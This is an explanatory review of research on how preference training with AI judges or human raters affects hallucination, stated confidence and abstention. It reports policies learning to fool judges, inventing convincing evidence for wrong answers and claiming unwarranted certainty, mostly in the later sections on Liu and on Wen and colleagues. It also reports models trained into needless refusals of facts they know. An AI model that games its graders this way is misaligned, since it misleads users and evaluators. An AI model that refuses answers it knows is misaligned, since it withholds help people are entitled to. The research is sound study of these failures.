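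These are still judgements by AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on other answers, using a score that averages accuracy on criteria the experts judged met and criteria they judged unmet. The panel members scored about 79 to 81 out of 100 and GPT-4o-mini 75 to 76, so the panel is only slightly closer to the experts. Each configuration also had only one training run. Liu and colleagues found that a policy could deceive judges it had never trained against, which makes agreement between three strong models weaker evidence. In this case, though, the panel marked the trained policy down, so the extra length of its answers evidently did not sway the panel.

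### Does preference training increase hallucination?

The rubrics in that study were unusually explicit about what to include, but early evidence suggests that ordinary preference training can also produce more false claims. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2 70B to follow instructions, had the resulting model judge its own answers to about 20,000 more instructions, and used its judgments to form preference pairs for DPO.

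The training succeeded by the usual measure, AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model chooses between two answers. This judge preferred the new policy's answer to the old one's 72.9% of the time. The effect on factual claims was less clear. The next table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer on three sets of requests, and the average precision as measured by FActScore.

| Requests | True claims, before and after | False claims, before and after | Precision, before and after |
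|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 to 24.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 | 44.7% to 42.3% |
| Factual requests from AlpacaEval | 16.7 to 22.9 | 29.0 to 34.6 | 38.6% to 41.6% |
| FAVA, a mixed set of knowledge questions | 21.2 to 28.1 | 25.8 to 26.8 | 54.4% to 52.9% |

The policy made more false claims on all three sets, but it also made more true ones. For biographies, it added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per answer, so about 30% of the added claims were correct. For the AlpacaEval requests, a little over half of the added claims were correct, which raised the policy's precision because its previous average was lower. On FAVA, the added claims were mostly true but the precision score fell, probably because the score gives every answer equal weight, while long answers dominate the claim counts.

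A judge's preference for detail lowers precision when the policy keeps writing after it has run out of facts it learned, but not necessarily otherwise. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the preference-trained policy wrote detailed biographies of a little-known actress and a well-known actor. The actress's biography had many wrong facts, while the actor's was mostly correct.

More recent measurements are also mixed. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied standard DPO to seven models, using preference data labelled by both people and AI judges. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the factuality of new answers from 0 to 10 and counted every answer below 5 as a hallucination.

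| Model | Hallucination rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |

The rate rose in five models and fell in two. The researchers emphasize the rises, but the average over all seven hardly changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%, because Qwen3-8B improved so much. The two models that improved had initially hallucinated the most. The preferences may have helped models that initially gave poor answers and slightly harmed those that were already fairly accurate. Seven models are too few to confirm this pattern, but it is worth testing.

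Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the rises to preferences for fluent and confident answers. As an illustration not taken from their data, they suggest that when the question is the capital of Australia, an annotator may prefer a sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain and correct "Canberra". Their experiment doesn't separate the AI judges' preferences from the human ones, so it can't show which caused the rises. GPT-4o-mini, which produced the scores, is also an AI judge, although it was asked specifically about factual errors.

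These studies suggest that preference training often increases the number of false claims when it makes answers longer, and that precision can rise or fall depending on the policy's knowledge of the subject. They don't support a general rule that preference training makes models hallucinate more.

### Answers that contain more than the policy knows

False claims have causes other than a judge's mistakes. In a pilot experiment, Lin and colleagues had a smaller Llama-2 model write some biographies from memory and others with the help of documents from a search. The biographies written with documents had a precision of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% for those written from memory. For DPO, the researchers then used the more accurate set as the chosen answers and the other set as the rejected ones.

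Precision fell to 23.5%, far below where it started. False claims per biography rose from about 24 before DPO to about 35. The researchers think the chosen biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. The training pairs were not enough to teach it all those facts, but they could teach it to write the same sort of specific dates and details, which it then had to invent for new people.

When the model instead wrote both answers in each pair from memory and FActScore chose the more accurate one, precision rose to 41.6%. The preferred answer in both experiments was the more accurate biography, so the difference probably comes from whose knowledge the chosen answers contained.

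Kang, Wallace and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2024 in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. As Lin and colleagues summarize it, models tend to hallucinate when they face unfamiliar questions, and training them to give less detail or decline to answer such questions can make them more factual. (Whether a judge rewards a model for declining is a question about confidence as well as truth.)

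This matters for developers who use a stronger model's answers as the chosen half of their pairs, as *Olmo 3* did with answers from Qwen3-32B, another developer's model. Even with a perfect judge, training on such pairs could teach a policy to imitate knowledge it lacks. Lin and colleagues tested retrieved documents, though, not a stronger model's answers. Pairs that the policy writes itself avoid this problem and leave only the judge's errors.

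### Good results from AI labels

The strongest evidence for AI labels comes from studies that judged the trained models by preference, not by whether their claims were true. Lee and colleagues compared a policy trained on AI feedback with one trained on human feedback, and human raters liked the two policies' summaries about equally. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also reported good results from a weak model's labels.

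*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports clear gains when a judge can compare each answer with a good reference answer. Llama-3-8B trained this way scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. Both scores come from AI judges, and Arena-Hard is the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy excelled. The scores alone don't show that the models' answers became more truthful, though nothing suggests that these models used deception.

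These results are still evidence that AI labels help produce answers that people or strong models prefer, which is often what developers want. A weak judge may be good at recognizing a clear summary or a well-organized reply. The results would be misleading only as evidence about factual claims, which none of the studies counted.

Tian and colleagues provide favourable evidence about truthfulness itself. They sampled several answers to each request, estimated the truthfulness of every claim, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the higher average score. In one version, a model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other version used no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and had Llama-1-7B answer it 20 times. If 16 of the answers agreed, the claim scored 0.8.

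"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" reports that its 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. Llama-2-chat had ordinary preference training on human labels. Only the version trained with Wikipedia as a reference made both more true statements and fewer false ones than the model before direct preference optimization (DPO), but the version trained without references came close.

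So a fairly weak model can supply useful truth labels without an answer key. The procedure probably helps because the model answers the question without seeing the polished answer, so it can't defer to it as Zhou's judge did. But the score depends only on how consistently the model answers the question, and doesn't check whether its usual answer matches the original claim. If the model said "cello" all 20 times, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute would get a perfect score. The method works to the extent that models make most of their errors on subjects where their answers vary, and it would miss a widespread misconception.

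Chaduvula and colleagues corrected existing preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and whenever the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. They also gave more weight to pairs that contrasted a factual answer with a hallucinated one. With these changes, all seven models hallucinated less than after standard DPO, and six hallucinated less than before any DPO. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Since GPT-4o-mini provided both the labels and the final scores, some of this improvement could come from the models learning to match its labels rather than making fewer false claims. But Qwen2.5-14B also improved on TruthfulQA, a test with fixed answers, where it went from choosing the correct answer 50.0% of the time to 58.5%.

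A judge that rewards precision can push a model to make fewer claims, since that is the easiest way to make fewer false ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that the more factual answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one, so DPO may simply teach the model to be brief. To avoid this, it uses only pairs of similar length.

Lin and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off. They trained one policy only on factuality pairs, which they made with a judge that consulted retrieved documents. Its biographies averaged 23.9 false claims, compared with 35.0 after ordinary preference training, but they also contained fewer true claims, 19.8 compared with 24.6. On AlpacaEval, the GPT-4 judge preferred this policy to the ordinary one only 40.8% of the time. A policy trained on both factuality pairs and ordinary preference pairs averaged 30.3 false claims and 23.7 true ones per biography,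 and the judge preferred it to the ordinary one 51.7% of the time.

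## How training on judges' preferences produces unwarranted confidence

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model's best guess is 1932. It can write "It opened in 1932" or "I think it was 1932, but I'm not sure". It can add a figure, such as 90% confidence, or it can withhold the guess and answer "I don't know". The wording, the figure and the choice to answer all affect how much the user trusts the model. Training on a judge's preferences can push each of them towards more certainty than the model's accuracy supports.

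### Hedged answers get lower marks

Researchers can test whether a judge responds to tone by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing only how certain it sounds. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added confident phrases ("I am confident that") or hedges ("I'm not sure") that language models often use, and human annotators corrected the results. The judges also saw a reference answer, so they could assess correctness without relying on tone. In a second test, the judges had to choose the correct answer from a pair for each of 823 instructions.

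The first three columns of figures show how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 wrote. The last two show how often the judge picked the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Plain | With a confident phrase | With a hedge | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
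| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Adding a hedge to correct answers halved the rate at which Llama-3-8B accepted them. When comparing pairs of answers, this judge preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. In those cases, DPO would treat the wrong answer as the chosen response, and the policy would learn from both its content and its tone. The larger judges were mostly less sensitive to hedges, but GPT-4o still rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without the hedge.

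Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a judge could reasonably read one of the hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as declining to answer. Still, human annotators were almost equally accurate with and without the hedges on a sample of the same material.

In most cases, confident phrases also made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, so these judges preferred plain statements to both hedges and declarations of certainty. A policy trained on their verdicts would learn to leave out its doubts, which is harder to notice than explicit claims of certainty.

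The effect can be larger when neither answer is clearly wrong. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score answers to job-interview questions. Every model preferred confident answers, which averaged 3.28, to hedged ones, which averaged 2.61. An employer might count confidence as a merit, though, so this is weaker evidence of an error than the tests with factual answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness among the biases it tests for, and controls answer length so that a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the result.

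### Reward models prefer a higher number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence in a similar way. They took pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each reply. They chose high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and included an instruction explaining the scale.

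When two replies differed only in this figure, the reward models consistently preferred the reply with the higher one. A good judge would prefer the higher figure for a correct reply and the lower figure for a wrong one, but these models preferred the higher figure even for replies that RewardBench ranks as worse. They also chose the worse reply much more often than before when it had the high figure and the better reply had the low one.

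The policy can raise its stated confidence from 4 to 9 without changing its answer. If the reward rises with stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, the policy gets the most reward by always claiming high confidence.

### When guessing pays

A policy that is unsure can also abstain, for example by writing "I don't know". Suppose the judge accepts abstentions at rate a, and let t and f again be the rates at which it accepts correct and wrong answers. If the policy's answer has a chance p of being correct, training favours answering over abstaining when the chance of approval exceeds a:

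p·t + (1 − p)·f > a.

The judge in Zhou's main experiment had t = 0.96 and f = 0.65 before training. If a policy has a 20% chance of being right, this judge accepts 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.65, or 71%, of its answers. Answering therefore gets more reward than abstaining unless the judge accepts more than 71% of abstentions, and a judge asked whether an answer is correct would probably accept very few. If f is greater than a, even a policy with no knowledge of the subject gets more reward by guessing than by abstaining.

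Solving for p gives the chance of being right above which answering pays:

p > (a − f) / (t − f).

With gold labels, t is 1 and f is 0, so the condition is p > a. A developer who wants the policy to answer only when it is more likely right than wrong can give abstentions a reward of 0.5. With Zhou's judge, the reward would have to be about 0.81 for the same effect, and adding just 0.05 to it would raise the chance of being right required for answering from 50% to about 66%. The setting would also stop working if the policy learned to write more convincing errors. By the end of Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, and at that rate guessing would again bring more reward than abstaining for any p.

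As a judge, Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were unhedged and 13% when they were hedged. It also accepted far more of the correct answers when they were unhedged, so a model trained on its judgments earns more reward by leaving out the hedge, however likely the answer is to be right. Rejecting more hedged wrong answers makes the judge more accurate on those answers, but it still trains the model not to express uncertainty.

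### Guessing under error-free grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a grader can reward guessing even if it never makes an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. In the inequality, t is 1 and both f and a are 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

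Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models learn to guess because developers optimise them for tests that give no credit for abstaining, as was the case for nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed. They also trace many false answers to the initial training on text, in which a model sees some facts too rarely to learn them. Later rewards then influence whether it guesses or admits that it doesn't know.

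A fallible judge gives the model a much stronger incentive to guess. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average when graded against gold labels. With a judge that accepts 65% of wrong answers, it scores about 0.65. A convincing guess scores even higher, and an exact date may well look more convincing than "sometime in autumn".

Errors by the judge also undermine the usual remedy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level c. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c/(1 − c) points. For c = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with gold labels, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) describes training rewards with the same values and threshold.

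A judge can only penalize the errors it detects. If it accepts 65% of wrong answers, a policy whose guesses are all wrong still earns an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 points per guess, which is better than abstaining. In general, the earlier inequality applies with c in place of a, so the penalty deters such guesses only if c is higher than the judge's false-positive rate. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grading a benchmark may score an incorrect bluff as correct, but their proof assumes a right-or-wrong grader and doesn't cover how such errors affect the penalty.

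Developers have chosen very different rewards for abstaining. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), "I don't know" costs a point on questions that have an answer, while a wrong answer costs nothing. This stops the policy from refusing questions it could answer, but it also makes any guess better than admitting ignorance. (The policy does earn a reward for abstaining on questions that have no answer.)

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by contrast, rewards expressing uncertainty as much as answering correctly. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The inequality implies that the policy should have abstained whenever it had any doubt, but it still gave many wrong answers. The inequality therefore predicts the direction in which a reward pushes a policy, but not how far the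 policy will move in a limited amount of training.

### A lenient judge and a strict one

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this incentive in 814 runs that trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Either an answer key or one of several AI judges graded the answers. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

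At its default threshold, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones. Answering therefore brought a higher average reward than the 0.5 for abstaining, and the policies learned to answer everything. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 after training with this judge and 11 after training with the answer key. The two versions differed only in the grader, so this is good evidence that a lenient judge can cause unwarranted answers.

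Making the judge stricter caused the opposite problem. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had previously got right, such as those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still answered questions about present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the capitals it had refused to name right, which shows that it hadn't forgotten them.

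The inequality also helps explain this. At the strictest setting, the four judges that Yue and Vance compared accepted only 13 to 45% of correct answers about former states. Abstaining earns 0.5, so even a policy certain of its answer would earn more by saying "I don't know". The judges accepted 54 to 92% of correct answers about present-day states, so a policy certain of its answer there would earn more by giving it.

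A few training examples were enough to cause these refusals. The training set contained 12 capitals of former states that Llama knew. The researchers copied the verdicts of a moderately strict judge and changed only the verdicts on those 12. On new questions, Llama refused to give 5% of the capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances, and 90% when all were rejections. The overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem, so a developer could replace overconfidence with needless refusals without noticing.

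*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examines how closely GRPO follows the option with the higher reward. In one task, a model says whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns a fixed reward b, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. The verdict "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, calling a faulty program buggy earns p·r on average.

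When p·r started above b, no run ended with the model abandoning the answer that the checker could test. This held in seven set-ups, including one where the fixed reward was for saying "I don't know" to maths problems. When p·r started slightly below b, some runs still recovered because the model got better at producing valid evidence. But runs that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same initial average reward, always collapsed when p·r started below b, because better evidence didn't increase the reward.

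Raising the reward for honesty also helps only up to a point. When the reward was three times the break-even level, two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. In another task, judging whether a conclusion followed from given rules, a simple classifier could still predict the right answer from the internal activations of a model that had learned to bluff. As with the refused capitals, training had changed the model's stated answers more than its ability to work out the right ones.

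### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes graphs of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers matched how often they were right. Afterwards they matched much less well. A 2022 result suggests that such damage can be partly superficial. As *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarizes it, models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until researchers adjusted their temperature, a single setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

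Later studies often ask the model to state its confidence and measure the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. A model that states 90% for every answer and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

Leng and colleagues found that models stated high confidence more often after PPO or DPO training than before it. The calibration errors were less consistent than their summary suggests. In their tests of Llama-3-8B on six datasets with two ways of prompting, ordinary PPO lowered the error in nine of the twelve comparisons.

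Better accuracy accounts for much of that improvement in at least one case. When the model reasoned through grade-school maths problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. A model that always claimed complete certainty would have had errors of 0.45 before and 0.26 after. The calibration error fell because more of the answers were right, and there is little sign that the model had learned to give wrong answers lower confidence.

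In another version, Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence figure in some of the PPO prompts, so the reward model scored the figures along with the answers. Calibration error was higher after PPO than before it in nine of the twelve comparisons. This fits the reward models' preference for high figures and is the study's best evidence that the preference affects the policy.

Training on correct labels can produce similar overconfidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the calibration error ended at 0.37, which equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model always claimed certainty. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, but the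 calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again equal to the share of wrong answers. After training, the model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

DPO can worsen a model's calibration even when the preference pairs are correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways. Ordinary training to imitate the correct labels gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. On the classification tasks, each DPO pair contrasted a correct label with a random incorrect one, so the pairs contained no judging errors. DPO rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers regardless of how often answers of that kind are right, which probably explains part of the difference.

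Overconfidence may have other causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that may also be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to the chat format, because models trained to follow instructions express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

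Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to curb its unwarranted confidence. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 leading models were told how many points a wrong answer would lose and asked to maximize their expected score. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 point to 100. Other large models, tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), abstained more as the confidence required to answer rose, but their abstention rates didn't match the instruction. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% confident to answer.

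These results make it hard to attribute overconfidence in general to AI judges. Training can produce it even when every label is correct, and a judge or reward model that favours certainty can make it worse. The comparison by Yue and Vance comes closest to isolating the judge's contribution, but it measures whether the policy answers, not the tone or stated confidence of its answers.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

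A developer can reward the policy for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is large when the policy is confident in a wrong answer or doubtful of a right one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If only calibration were rewarded, a policy could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

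To create uncertainty in the training data, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer some of the HotpotQA questions. The table compares the original model, a model trained on correctness alone, and a model trained with RLCR.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
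| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also halved the original model's error on the other datasets to 0.21, which is still large. Part of the gain came from having the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, its error on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the 0.37 from training on correctness alone.

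These results depend on gold labels. If a judge's verdict replaces y, the best value of q is the chance that the judge will approve, p·t + (1 − p)·f. With Zhou's starting rates, a policy that is right 20% of the time does best by claiming 71% confidence. With the rates after training, it does best by claiming about 92%. The policy would predict the judge's approval well but greatly overstate its accuracy.

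Leng and colleagues' two remedies have the same limitation. If the reward model gives a convincing false answer a high score, either remedy can teach the policy to be more confident in it. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The second keeps the reward model unchanged and gives the policy extra reward for high confidence when a reply scores above the recent average, and for low confidence when it scores below. Both usually lowered the calibration error, and neither needed extra gold labels. With Llama-3-8B answering commonsense questions directly, for example, the second method gave an error of 0.05, compared with 0.17 for ordinary PPO.

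A judge's own probabilities can be miscalibrated too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used them as the reward, and on hard problems they averaged 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge was overconfident where a warning was most needed, but slightly underconfident on the full training set. *CALIBER* (2026), which also trains models to state their confidence, checks maths answers with rules and symbolic methods first and uses an AI judge only as a fallback.

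Imperfect labels can still help. *LoVeC* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to attach confidence scores to claims in long answers, using preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o. When Llama labelled its own answers instead, the results were slightly worse but still better than the best earlier method's.

Yue and Vance trained policies without a judge or an answer key. Before training, they sampled several answers to each question, then rewarded the policy for giving its most common answer where the samples agreed and for abstaining where they didn't. On new questions, the trained policies' average score against the true answers was within 0.2 points out of 100 of the score from training with the answer key. The policies also kept answering about nine in ten of the questions about capitals that training with the strict judge had taught policies to refuse. But like the consistency scores that Tian and colleagues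 used, this method rewards a false answer if most of the samples agree on it.

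## The same effect with human evaluators

Human evaluators also approve wrong answers that look right, and a model trained for their approval could learn to write more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect on reading questions and programming problems. A critique from 2026 found serious faults in the experiment, so the evidence is weaker than the original figures suggest.

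### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward: true correctness, or the gold label; the verdict of a person with limited time; and the automatic substitute for human verdicts that the policy trains on, usually a reward model. A policy that exploits the substitute's weaknesses will mislead people too if they share those weaknesses, but if they don't, they may see through its answers immediately.

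The experiment used two datasets. QuALITY has questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. APPS has programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

For QuALITY, the researchers trained one policy with a task-specific reward model and another with a general one. The task-specific model learned from people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them. The general model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies.

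The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest APPS tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Human verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

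The researchers used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters. Afterwards, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial round, and they paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

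Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setting | Approval rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

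The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the rise in approval equals the increase in wrong approvals minus the increase in wrong rejections, and the rise in wrong verdicts equals the sum of the two increases. With the task-specific reward model, wrong approvals therefore rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, and evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. In the other two settings, nearly all the additional errors were wrong approvals.

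Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' higher error rate after training. They used their full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones (71% and 76% in the two reading settings and 90% in programming). The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading setting).

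Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase there.

Both the original and the trained policies invented evidence for wrong answers to the reading questions, but evaluators found the trained policy's inventions more convincing. The trained policy also argued more consistently for its chosen answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to notice. The trained programming policy made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original policy's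 program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was easier to read, and the evaluator found the error.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that bugs and an unrealistic set-up may account for much of the effect. Their critique appeared on the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They agree that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in released systems whose developers optimised for users' feedback, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF.

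On the reading questions, the reward model received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the passage. It therefore couldn't check the argument against the text and could do little more than score how convincing it sounded. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so readers had no reason to suspect a problem.

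The policy received the passage during training, but the software cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and GPT-4o judged the shortened one insufficient for answering 86 to 88% of the questions. A policy that can't find the answer can still earn more reward by arguing better. When they reran the original code, each trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

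The programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

They corrected one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model, by giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't handle such long inputs. They also changed the prompts and had the policy give its reasoning before its answer rather than after. In the original set-up, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50% while the reward rose. In the corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

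In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passage and withheld it from the reward model, as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This weakens their claim that the missing text alone caused the pattern, because the text was missing in this run too. It also shows that the original result depends on the choice of model or prompts. But the run can't rule out that the policy's wrong answers became more convincing, since that can happen without accuracy falling.

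Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. After the corrected training, the policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and they didn't measure whether people would accept more of those wrong answers than before.

Wen and his co-authors replied that the reward model's limitations were part of the design. A person with a few minutes can't check every answer against a long text, and the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations. Wen's team also said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that developers with little computing power may have no alternative.

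Their defence is reasonable for the reward model, since real judges often lack information. It is less convincing for the policy, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a passage would normally let it read the passage.

### What remains of the three settings

The result with the general reward model is now weak evidence about normal RLHF. Accuracy rose by 23 points in the corrected run, so the set-up probably caused the original failure to improve. Nobody has published a corrected run with the task-specific reward model, but that result is no more secure, because the reward model lacked the passage both when it learned from human verdicts and when it graded the policy.

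In those two settings, the human evaluators had the passage, unlike the reward model, but they still accepted 65 to 70% of the trained policy's wrong answers. A policy trained with a grader that can't see the passage can therefore learn to write arguments that convince people who have the passage but little time to read it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

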